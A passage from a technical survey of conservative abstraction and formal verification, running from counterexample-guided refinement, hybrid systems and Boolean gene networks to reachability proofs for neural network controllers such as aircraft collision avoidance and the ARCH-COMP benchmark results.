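Deleting the loop would make the statement true of the abstract graph, but would not prove it true of the light. A faulty light that could alternate between green and yellow forever would produce the same two-state graph, and without the loop, a program would wrongly conclude that this light must turn red too. In the earlier example of the hot battery, existential abstraction would keep a loop on "hot", so the graph would not prove that the battery must cool.

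Model checkers also require every state to have a successor, so a state in which the system is at rest gets an arrow to itself. For the tank with an open drain, merging "filling" and "settled below the rim" into "between zero and full" leaves the merged state with such an arrow, so the graph no longer implies that the tank always fills.

With the loops in place, any universal statement that is true of the abstract graph is also true of the original, even a statement that something eventually happens.

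### Simulation and bisimulation

The general form of this guarantee uses a *simulation relation*, which pairs states of the original graph with states of the abstract one. (The word has nothing to do with running a model.) It has three conditions:

- Paired states agree on the basic facts.
- Every starting state of the original has a partner that is a starting state of the abstract graph.
- If s is paired with a, and s has an arrow to t, then a has an arrow to some state paired with t.

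Applying the last condition repeatedly gives a matching abstract path for every original path. Existential abstraction always meets these conditions, since each state can be paired with its own class.

A *bisimulation* also requires the reverse. If s is paired with a, and a has an arrow to b, then s must have an arrow to some state paired with b. Every abstract starting state must also be paired with an original starting state. Every statement in CTL\*, including those that contain "possibly", is then either true in both graphs or false in both. The two-state traffic light fails this test because "go" has an arrow to red but green doesn't.

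Bisimulation is also stricter than Mallory and colleagues' requirement that merging states neither add nor remove paths. In the earlier boiler example, merging A (which leads to a safe shutdown) and B (which leads to a burst) into C adds no paths if the valve can jam during any start. But C and B are not bisimilar, because C has an arrow to the safe shutdown and B does not. For example, "a boiler at normal pressure can still shut down safely" is true of C but false of B.

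### Refinement guided by false alarms

If an abstract graph gives a false alarm, some of its classes are too broad. An early automatic remedy, which Kurshan published in 1994, left out most of a design's variables and brought them back when a false alarm showed that they mattered. Each variable was either fully present or absent. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, proposed a method that makes smaller changes by splitting one class at a time. It has four steps:

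1. Build a coarse abstract graph. The program separates two states only if some condition in the design or the statement distinguishes them.
2. Check the statement. If it is true of the abstract graph, it is true of the design, and the program stops. Otherwise the model checker returns a *counterexample*, a path on which the statement fails.
3. Replay the counterexample in the original design. The program takes all the real starting states in the first class, finds their successors in the second class, and continues along the path. If any states remain at the end, the alarm is real.
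4. If the replay runs out of states, split the class where it got stuck and return to step 2.

The first step resembles a modeller's choice of landmarks, but the conditions can compare variables with each other. Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the design tests only the conditions x < y, x = y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values then fall into five classes. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same class because x equals y in both and y isn't 2 in either.

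Clarke and colleagues illustrate the replay with a design that has 12 states in four classes. The counterexample passes through the classes in order:

| Class | Members | Members the replay reaches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Third | 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| Fourth | 10, 11, 12 | none |

The replay gets stuck at state 9, which has no arrow into the fourth class. The abstract graph has such an arrow only because of state 7, which the design never reaches. To remove the false alarm, the program must put 7 and 9 in different classes. State 8 can go in either class, because the replay doesn't reach it and it has no arrow into the fourth class.

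Such leftover states make it hard to find the smallest adequate split. Clarke and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their program uses a faster rule that separates the states where the replay got stuck from the rest of the class. Here it produces {9} and {7, 8}. The rule may create more classes than necessary, but it always removes the false alarm.

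A counterexample to an "eventually" statement ends in a loop, and the program must check whether the design can really follow that loop forever. It needs to replay the loop at most one more time than there are states in the loop's smallest class. If the replay gets that far, it has visited some state in that class twice, so the design has a real loop. For the traffic light, "go" has two members, so three rounds are enough. The replay goes from red to green to yellow, then fails because yellow leads out of "go". The program splits "go" back into green and yellow, and the proof succeeds.

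The procedure always finishes if the design is finite and the statement's counterexamples are paths or loops. In the worst case, it splits every class into single states and recovers the original graph.

Clarke and colleagues tested their program on seven designs against the same model checker with a simpler reduction, which removes only variables that can't affect the statement being checked. The new method was faster on all seven, by factors of about 1.2 to 41. They also tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 memory elements and 10,000 lines of code, which two other model checkers couldn't handle. The new program abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, needed only three refinements, and found a subtle error.

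### Systems that both switch and flow

A *hybrid system* combines continuous change with discrete switching. Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger, in *Qualitative Reasoning and Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a thermostat with two modes, where x is the temperature:

| Mode | Equation | May switch when | Must switch before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | x′ = −x | x ≤ 70 | x falls to 60 |
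| Heater on | x′ = 100 − x | x ≥ 80 | x rises to 100 |

Replaying a counterexample is harder in such a system than in a circuit because each class contains infinitely many states. In *Series of Abstractions for Hybrid Automata* (2002), Tiwari and Khanna built the finite graph with a method close to qualitative simulation. They tracked the signs of polynomials, which can combine several variables, whereas QSIM compares each variable with its own landmarks.

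For the thermostat, the procedure works as follows:

1. Collect the polynomials that matter in the equations and conditions. Here they are x, x − 60, x − 70, x − 80 and x − 100.
2. Add the derivative of each polynomial unless its sign already follows from the others. With the heater on, the derivative of x − 80 is 100 − x, whose sign is the opposite of that of x − 100. The other derivatives add nothing new either.
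3. Keep the combinations of signs that some real temperature satisfies. Five polynomials have 3⁵, or 243, combinations, but a temperature can't be above 80 and below 70. Only 11 remain, one for each of the five thresholds and one for each of the six ranges around them.
4. Draw an arrow wherever the derivatives allow one. A polynomial that is positive and falling may reach zero next, but one that is positive and rising may not.

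Step 3 uses a decision procedure that can always determine whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Two modes with 11 positions each make 22 states. A thermostat that starts at 80 degrees with the heater off can reach ten of them, all strictly between 60 and 100 degrees. The proof assumes the limits in the table's last column, so it doesn't apply if the real heater sometimes fails to come on by 60 degrees.

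Polynomials with several variables can express facts that landmarks can't. Take a frictionless spring with the equations x′ = v and v′ = −x, which starts in the middle at velocity V\*. Let

p = x² + v² − V\*².

Then p′ = 2xv + 2v(−x) = 0. Since p starts at zero, it stays zero. This removes the growing and shrinking oscillations from the graph, as the energy filter does. If friction changes the second equation to v′ = −x − v, then p′ = −2v², which is never positive. The graph then shows that the block never passes through the middle faster than it did at the start.

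This proof covers less than QSIM's model did because it needs a definite equation. The equation x″ = −x describes one particular spring, whereas Kuipers's constraints allowed any increasing restoring force. Someone also has to think of p, because the automatic steps don't produce it. Differentiating x gives v and differentiating v gives −x, so the procedure stops with only the signs of x and v. The resulting graph is the familiar loop that doesn't show whether the swings are shrinking. Tiwari's later article, *Abstractions for Hybrid Systems*, presented new ways to discover useful sets of conditions.

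In other systems, differentiation keeps producing new polynomials. Gueuziec and colleagues apply the method to the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, in which

x′ = 1 + ax²y − (b + 1)x.

Each round of differentiation gives longer expressions. Stopping after two rounds leaves eight polynomials in the first mode, with up to 3⁸ (6,561) combinations of signs. The user has to choose the stopping point before knowing how much detail they will need to answer the question. Stopping early can leave more false alarms, but it can't make the graph miss a real behaviour, because each additional polynomial only splits existing states.

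A different scheme avoids dividing up the continuous motion. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari, in *Relational Abstractions For Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, relate each state directly to the states that the system might reach at some later time. With the thermostat's heater off, for example, a positive temperature falls but stays positive, so

0 < later temperature ≤ present temperature.

This one rule replaces the chain of temperature ranges for that mode. A program can treat the rule as a single discrete step and apply tools made for software. The rule doesn't record how long the step takes, so it can't show by itself that the room cools within an hour.

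### The size of finite abstractions in 2025 and 2026

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) traces how researchers extended *refinement* based on counterexamples from finite programs to systems with clocks and then to hybrid systems. Refinement is guaranteed to finish on finite programs but not, in general, on continuous systems, because it can keep splitting a continuous range forever.

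Many current methods divide the range of each variable into small intervals and treat each resulting cell as one state. At 100 intervals per variable, a system with six variables has a trillion cells. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) describes a consensus that a finite abstraction accurate enough to be useful is often too large to compute.

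One response is to reduce the number of variables first. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes an approach in which engineers replace a large system with a simpler continuous one, divide that into cells, design a controller for the cells, and transfer the result back to the original system. The guarantee has to allow for the errors of both simplifications. If the simpler system can be wrong by 3 degrees and the cells by another 2, the controller has to keep the abstract temperature below 95 degrees to ensure that the real one stays below 100.

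Other researchers relax the definition of bisimulation. An *approximate bisimulation* lets paired states differ by up to a fixed tolerance, provided each can keep matching the other's steps. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) develops a version with more than one resolution. It also reviews methods that learn an abstraction from sampled transitions, including one that trains a neural network on a system's rates of change and turns the network into a hybrid system. Samples alone cannot establish how the system behaves at the points between them, so such a method has the coverage guarantee only if a separate proof shows that the learned abstraction matches the original everywhere, within a known error.

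### Gene networks without numbers

Biologists often know which genes switch each other on or off but have few measurements of how fast this happens. In his 2004 review, de Jong argued that qualitative simulation could give stronger results for restricted classes of equations with useful mathematical properties. He and his colleagues had built a program that took this approach to gene networks, Genetic Network Analyzer.

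In its models, a gene's protein breaks down in proportion to its amount, and production depends on whether other proteins are above or below certain thresholds. In the simplest case, with x for the amount of a protein,

x′ = k − gx while the gene is on, and x′ = −gx while it is off.

The user needs only the order of the thresholds and of target levels such as k/g, not values for k and g. Until some protein crosses a threshold, each protein's amount moves towards a fixed target and can't reverse, so there is no chatter.

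Suppose two genes, A and B, repress each other. Each shuts down when the other's protein passes a threshold, and an active gene can produce enough protein to pass it. If both proteins start below their thresholds, both rise. If A's protein reaches its threshold first, it shuts down B and stays high while B's protein falls. If B's gets there first, the reverse happens. Apart from an exact tie, these are the only two possible outcomes, and they can be predicted without numerical values.

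The program can pass its graph of states to a model checker, which looks for paths that match laboratory observations, such as a protein's concentration rising and then falling. If the graph has the coverage guarantee, an observation that matches no path rules out the model, as in diagnosis with QSIM.

In *Qualitative networks*, Schaub, Henzinger and Fisher (2007) modelled how the Notch and Wnt signalling pathways interact in mammalian skin. Each element of their model has one of a few levels of activity. They used formal verification to check whether the model agreed with the experiments it was based on. When a model disagrees with the data, their method is to revise it and test the new hypotheses on a computer. Their algorithm for finding steady states could handle a system with 144 elements and about 10⁸⁶ states.

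### A three-gene network that Boolean rules get wrong

Paulevé, Kolčák and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reconciling qualitative, abstract, and scalable modeling of biological networks* that the most widely used coarse models of gene networks lack the coverage guarantee. Biologists rely on this guarantee when they reject a model because it can't reproduce an observation.

These models are *Boolean networks*, in which each gene is either on or off and a logical rule determines which state it moves towards. Under *synchronous* updating, all the genes update at once. Under *asynchronous* updating, one gene updates at a time, although a more general version allows any number to update together.

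Paulevé and colleagues' simplest example has three genes and an outside signal:

- Gene 1 turns on when the signal is on.
- Gene 2 turns on when gene 1 is on.
- Gene 3 turns on when gene 2 is on and gene 1 is off.

All three genes are off at first, and then the signal comes on and stays on. Only gene 1 can change, so it turns on. Then only gene 2 can change, so it turns on. Gene 3 needs gene 1 to be off, so it never turns on, and the network stops changing. Synchronous and asynchronous updating give the same result.

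In real cells, gene 3 can turn on for a while. Quantitative models predict this for some reaction rates, and experiments with engineered gene circuits confirm it. The level of gene 1 rises gradually. Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 at 30 per cent of gene 1's full level and blocks gene 3 at 70 per cent. While gene 1 is between those levels, gene 2 can build up and turn on gene 3. A Boolean model has only one boundary between "off" and "on", so gene 1 starts to activate gene 2 and block gene 3 at the same moment.

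This doesn't contradict the proof for existential abstraction, because nobody derived the Boolean arrows from a quantitative network. Suppose someone did, and counted gene 1 as "on" above 30 per cent. The class "genes 1 and 2 on, gene 3 off" would then include cells in which gene 1 is at 50 per cent. Gene 3 can rise in those cells, so existential abstraction would add an arrow from this class to the one in which all three genes are on, which the Boolean rules omit. A small set of states therefore doesn't show that a model covers every possible behaviour unless the arrows allow for everything the members of each class can do.

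The omission could have misled biologists into thinking that the real circuit must contain additional connections. Paulevé and colleagues found that no other Boolean logic for these three connections reproduces the observed behaviour, so someone using asynchronous updating would have tried every rule without success.

### Most permissive Boolean networks

Paulevé and colleagues solved the problem by changing how the rules run and leaving the rules themselves alone. In a *most permissive* Boolean network, a gene can be off, rising, on or falling. While it is rising or falling, it may count as on for one gene and off for another, since nobody knows their thresholds. The three-gene network can then produce the missing behaviour:

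| Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | What allows the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | starting state |
| rising | off | off | the signal is on |
| rising | rising | off | gene 1 counts as on for gene 2 |
| rising | on | off | gene 2 finishes rising |
| rising | on | rising | gene 1 counts as off for gene 3 |
| rising | on | on | gene 3 finishes rising |
| on | on | on | gene 1 finishes rising |
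| on | on | falling | gene 1 is now fully on, which blocks gene 3 |
| on | on | off | gene 3 finishes falling |

Paulevé and colleagues proved that if a most permissive Boolean network can't get from one state to another, neither can any more detailed model that follows the same logic, whether that model uses several levels of activity or differential equations. In the detailed model, a gene at its lowest level counts as off, a gene at its highest level counts as on, and one in between may count as either. The model follows the same logic if it increases a gene's activity only when some such reading of the other genes makes that gene's Boolean rule true, and decreases it only when some reading makes the rule false.

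A second theorem shows that if a most permissive network can get from one on-off state to another, at least one model with several levels of activity can too. Predictions about which states are reachable are therefore never spurious when judged against the whole family of detailed models. Say and Akın's impossibility result still stands, because it concerns a much richer modelling language, in which a modeller can fix quantities at exact values.

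The additional freedom also makes the networks easier to analyse. To find out whether an asynchronous network can reach a given state, a program may have to explore nearly all its states, and such studies usually stop at 50 to 100 genes. In a most permissive network with n genes, any reachable state can be reached by a path of at most 3n steps. Along this path, genes first leave their starting states and begin to rise or fall, then some of them reverse, and finally all of them finish changing. A program can search directly for a path of this form, and the search is fast as long as no gene both activates and represses the same target, a common assumption in biology.

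The program found the *attractors* that a network could reach, which are the smallest sets of states that the network can't leave once it enters them. In gene networks, attractors often represent types of cell. On an ordinary processor, the program analysed random networks of 1,000 genes in a fraction of a second and networks of 100,000 in less than 50 seconds.

Paulevé and colleagues used published models to check whether the more permissive rules would allow every cell to turn into every other type, which would make the predictions worthless. In a model of tumour invasion, the most permissive network matched the asynchronous analysis for all the combinations of mutations. In both, cell death was unreachable when loss of the p53 gene's function was combined with excess Notch activity.

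They also reanalysed a 101-component model of T cells, a type of immune cell. The original study examined which changes in a cell's surroundings would turn one subtype into another, but the model was so large that this required simplifying it and using model checking. The most permissive analysis worked on the full network, converted to on-off form, and found the same conversions with much less computation.

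In these comparisons, the new rules kept the exclusions that biologists had relied on. The comparisons can't show how often the older rules have led someone to discard a correct model, since discarded models are rarely published. The method can show that a cell could reach either of two attractors, but it gives no probabilities, and Paulevé and colleagues left open how to estimate how often the cell ends up in each.

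## Covering every behaviour of a neural network controller, 2017 to 2026

A robot chooses actions, unlike tanks and gene networks, which equations alone describe, so a list of everything that could happen has to include the robot's possible actions. Forbus (1988) extended the envisionment to include actions in *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation*.

Forbus's example is a kitchen with a tap, a stove and a pot, where the goal is to boil water. An ordinary envisionment keeps background facts fixed, such as where the pot stands and whether the stove is on, but Forbus's program varies the ones that an agent can change. It works out the physical states for every consistent combination of these facts, then adds an arrow for each possible action, such as moving the pot or flipping a switch. If several states fit an action's direct effects, the arrow leads to the one that has the most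 in common with the state before the action. Forbus called the result an *action-augmented envisionment*.

Without actions, the kitchen had 25 states. The agent could change 12 two-way settings and move the pot between three places, which could have produced 307,200 states (25 × 2¹² × 3). Most of these combinations were inconsistent, and the finished graph had 244 states and 1,054 arrows, 976 of which represented actions. A search of the graph found a correct ten-step plan for boiling the water. Forbus thought the method might suit power plants, where the physics is complicated but operators can do little besides flip switches and open or close valves.

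A graph of this kind covers anything an agent might do, however it decides. If no path leads to a hazard, no agent limited to those actions can cause it. Usually, though, some path does. For example, an agent could leave the stove on until the pot boils dry, so the graph can't prove that a particular kitchen robot won't. A proof about that robot has to use the robot's own rule for choosing actions.

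A *learned policy* is a rule for choosing actions, obtained by training and usually stored as a neural network. Its choice can vary within one qualitative state. A robot might leave the stove on at 60 degrees and switch it off at 95, though both temperatures belong to the state "heating, below the boiling point". So a program can delete an action's arrow from a state only if the policy never takes that action in that state.

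### Known exactly but hard to follow

The tank's drain curve was simple but unknown, except that outflow rises with the amount of water. A neural network is more complicated. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of earlier outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, often ReLU, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The weights are all in a file, so anyone can calculate what the network does in any one situation, but there are infinitely many situations, so they can't all be checked one by one.

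QSIM's constraints are little help here. An M⁺ constraint needs a function that always rises, but two ReLU units are enough to make one that rises and then falls:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1).

This function rises as x goes from 0 to 1 and falls after that. A modeller would have to split the function wherever it turns or flattens. A small network with 125 ReLU units has 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, combinations of active and inactive units. Most of these combinations cannot occur for any input, but finding out which ones can is hard.

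Verification programs therefore settle for bounds on the network's output. A typical method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, such as small boxes.
2. For each cell, bound the network's output, and list every action it might choose somewhere in the cell.
3. For each of those actions, use the equations of motion to find a region that contains every possible next state.
4. Draw an arrow to every cell that this region touches.

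The result is an existential abstraction with some extra arrows where the bounds are loose. The controller is therefore safe if no path leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one.

### How loose bounds cause a false alarm

Suppose a controller changes a state x at each step according to

next state = x − ReLU(x).

For any x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the next state is exactly 0. A program that bounds the two terms separately computes a range of 0 to 1 for each, so it computes a range of 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1 for their difference. If states below −0.75 are unsafe, the program raises a false alarm.

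QSIM made the same mistake with A + Z = A. To get −1, x would have to be 0 in one place and 1 in the other. Splitting the cell in half limits how far apart the two values can be:

| Cell | x | ReLU(x) | Calculated next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Lower half | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Upper half | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Neither half can reach −0.75, so the alarm disappears. The bounds are still wide, and narrowing them to ±0.01 would take 100 cells, even for this single variable.

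A program can do better by recording how the output depends on the input. On this cell, it can replace ReLU(x) with x and get x − x = 0 without any splitting. A cell that runs from −1 to 1 is harder, because ReLU bends at zero. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an existing technique that encloses the bend between straight lines. For this cell, the lines give three facts:

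- ReLU(x) ≥ 0
- ReLU(x) ≥ x
- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The second fact implies that x − ReLU(x) is never above 0. The third implies that it is never below (x − 1)/2, whose lowest value on the cell is −1. The calculated range is therefore −1 to 0, which is the exact range. Bounding x and ReLU(x) separately would have given −2 to 1.

Loose bounds cause larger errors when a program applies them repeatedly. In the example, the true state is 0 after one step and stays there. Starting from the range 0 to 1, separate bounds give −1 to 1 after one step, −2 to 1 after two and −3 to 1 after three, so the program would eventually raise an alarm wherever the danger line was. Many tools apply bounds repeatedly in this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a program calculates a set that must contain every next state, then repeats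 the calculation from that set. Together, the sets form a tube that contains all the real runs. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that combined a network with its surroundings often had large errors of this kind.

### Aircraft that must stay apart

The first network verifiers dealt with one decision at a time. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, could prove that a collision avoidance network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. But whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft move in between. Julian and Kochenderfer used the cell method to cover the whole series in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Earlier that year, they had tried it on aircraft and on a standard exercise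 called the mountain car in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*.

The ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems looks up its advice in tables too large for some aircraft computers. Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X and trained networks to imitate their tables. In the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, nine networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table. The networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9 per cent of the time, so evidence that the table was safe would not have been enough to show that the networks were safe.

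The system gives one of nine pieces of advice each second, such as "do not climb". In a near collision, the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The researchers divided the combinations of relative altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two meet horizontally into 653,600 cells, which were smallest where the altitudes were close. A verifier called Reluval took 5.54 processor-hours to find the advice that each network could give in each cell.

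The search began with all the cells in which the aircraft were 40 seconds from meeting. It treated any advice possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, marked every cell that could follow, and repeated this for each later second. It never marked a cell containing a near collision. The set of marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the meeting time, so the proof covers all later time, even if the aircraft fly on in the same direction at the same speed.

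This result assumed that a pilot who is told to climb accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, with similar fixed figures for most other advice. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed pilots some leeway in either direction:

| Leeway (feet per second squared) | Smallest vertical separation at the meeting time (feet) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
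| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

The failure in the last row could be a false alarm.

If a pilot may take up to three seconds to respond, the search reaches many near collisions. Suppose the other aircraft is just above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following older advice to climb. Once the pilot's aircraft passes above the other one, the system may then tell the pilot to climb. The network can keep reversing its advice like this while the pilot lags behind. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the search then found no near collisions.

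The system for turning left or right was much harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours. The search proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart if they turn at exactly the assumed rates, but it found a possible near collision when the rates had a slight leeway. The researchers then trained networks that give warnings more readily. These were safe with a leeway of 0.2 degrees per second, but the more frequent warnings are a burden to pilots.

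### Policies with an element of chance

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method also allows for faults. They trained networks to balance a pendulum and to balance a pole on a moving cart, and each action had a one-in-five chance of running twice. With these faults, failure is always possible in some situations, so the useful measure is its probability.

Their program starts with a box of states, rather than a fixed grid, and splits it until the network selects the same action throughout each part. To test for an action such as "push left", the program adds a final layer whose output is negative exactly when the network selects that action. If both bounds on this output are negative, the network always pushes left in the box, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise the program cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half.

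A model checker then finds the highest probability of failure over all the paths through the boxes. Every real run follows one of those paths, so this figure is an upper limit on the real probability. For the pendulum, the graph had up to about 160,000 states after only seven time steps. Fifty rounds of further splitting raised this to about 225,000 and revealed more starting positions from which failure was impossible within the seven steps. The analysis took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and about 30 for the cart.

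Some policies are themselves random, for example pushing left 70 per cent of the time. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the method to these policies by giving each action in a cell a range of probabilities. The program keeps splitting a cell until its ranges are narrow enough.

They also measured what happens when a program merges cells to save time. In one task, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps by hitting it with a paddle. When a new cell lay entirely inside an older one, the program could either keep both or use the older one for both:

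| Cell shape | Merged? | States | Minutes | Upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | no | 23,337 | 91 | 0.006 |
| Rectangle | yes | 7,796 | 30 | 0.63 |
| Octagon | no | 16,837 | 111 | 0 |
| Octagon | yes | 6,273 | 33 | 0 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball never stops, so the true probability of stopping is zero. All four limits are correct, but 63 per cent is too high to be useful. With rectangles, merging made the program three times as fast but turned a nearly clean result into a serious false alarm. With octagons, merging saved even more time without losing precision. An octagon has diagonal edges, so it can represent that a ball is low only when it is moving fast, whereas a rectangle also has to include slow, low balls. Merging octagons therefore adds fewer states that the ball can't reach.

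Even with octagons, merging sometimes loosened the limit. In a cruise control task, it raised the limit from 0.031 to 0.078 while cutting the time from 152 minutes to 60. For a pendulum with rectangular cells, merging left the limit at 0.057 and saved no time.

These results cover 6 to 20 steps. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity*, removed the time limit by looking for an *invariant*, a set of states that the system can't leave. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe one, the system is always safe. To confirm that the system can't leave the set, a program needs to check only that every single step from inside it ends inside it. They called this the first method for proving such networks safe over unlimited time, though the aircraft search had already done this on a fixed grid when its marked cells stopped changing.

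### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Since 2019, researchers have compared their tools on shared problems in ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 tasks in which a neural network controls a moving system. The tools mostly compute tubes instead of filling the whole space with cells, which would be impractical for the tasks with 12 state variables.

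These are the results of three of the tools on some of the tasks, with times in seconds:

| Task | State variables | Seconds of motion | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 1 | undecided | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | undecided |
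| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 5 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |

"Violated" here means a real failure, not a false alarm caused by loose bounds. CORA, for example, first runs random simulations. If one breaks a rule, CORA recalculates that run with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulations have small errors.

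The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but no tool solved the docking task, which has only four variables and simple equations of motion. The task's safety rule limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear rule for the failures. In CORA's attempt, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated tube grew too large to be useful.

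Frequent decisions also make verification harder, because bounding errors can build up at each step. In the cart-pole task, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting variables was cut to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the starting region. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe only for starting ranges one hundredth of the original width in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the region. Both proofs are valid, but they leave most of the original starting region unverified.

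An engineer who needs to prove how a network will behave can make the proof easier by changing how the network is trained. For the obstacle task, two networks were trained, one on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 parts to check the first network, but only 25 to check the second.

The choice of bounds also matters. *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called NNV divided the starting region of a single pendulum into 1,400 parts and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach used 12 parts and took 11 seconds. One reason for such differences is the shape a tool uses for its sets. In a *zonotope*, for instance, every quantity is written in terms of shared unknowns. If x is 0.5 + 0.5e, with e anywhere between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) is also 0.5 + 0.5e, and their difference is exactly 0.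 CORA uses a curved version of this shape, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) continues in the same direction.

The tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026 became faster on some tasks but proved essentially nothing new. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Both years had the same tasks and the same limits on network size, at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that programs can analyse some larger networks in isolation. The repeated exchange between the network and its surroundings remains difficult to analyse.

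One task reuses the climb-and-descend system, with slightly smaller networks. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other one and is descending towards it. CORA and CROWN-Reach each took under a second per case to reach these verdicts:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always uses the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot always uses the worst permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
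| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

This is consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof. Their search started 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet, when the system still had time to steer them away from such positions. The benchmark starts at 25 seconds and, for the next ten seconds, counts any vertical gap of 100 feet or less as unsafe, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting.

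### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof of this kind depends on a correct model of the surroundings. In the climb-and-descend proof, the other aircraft flies level. In the proof for turning, it flies at 185 feet per second and the protected aircraft at 200. When Julian and Kochenderfer made the speeds equal, they could no longer prove safety, partly because the calculated sets allowed the other aircraft to get closer than it really could. The cruise control benchmark covers a car ahead that brakes in one specified way, so a proof for it doesn't apply to a car that brakes harder. Engineers can write equations for cars and aircraft, but nobody can write them for most of what a language-model agent encounters.

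The network must also receive accurate measurements, or at least measurements with a known maximum error. In the ARCH-COMP tasks, it generally receives the true state. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance to the other aircraft by enlarging each cell before bounding the network's output. Reluval then took about a hundred times as long. The proof failed because in many cells the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so it could keep switching between them until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested penalising such reversals more heavily.

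A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain the network. If a controller keeps learning in use, its proof would soon stop applying. By contrast, if Forbus's graph of every possible action excludes a hazard, it does so for any policy limited to the same actions, including one that nobody has trained yet. An engineer can sometimes remove a dangerous action altogether, so that the proof no longer depends on the network.

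Most of the proofs also cover only a fixed period. A proof that two cars don't collide within five seconds doesn't rule out a collision in the sixth. An invariant, or a set of marked cells that stops growing, covers all later times too, whereas a tube that is still widening when the calculation ends covers only the period calculated.

The model also has to match the controller's timing. In most of the ARCH-COMP analyses, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. A tool called immrax instead assumes that the output changes continuously. For the single pendulum, the other tools proved that the controller meets its target, while immrax found a run that misses it. Both results can be right because they concern different controllers built from the same network. Results also seem to differ on the task of controlling a rotating body, but there the 2026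 report's table lists a violation by immrax while its text describes a proof.

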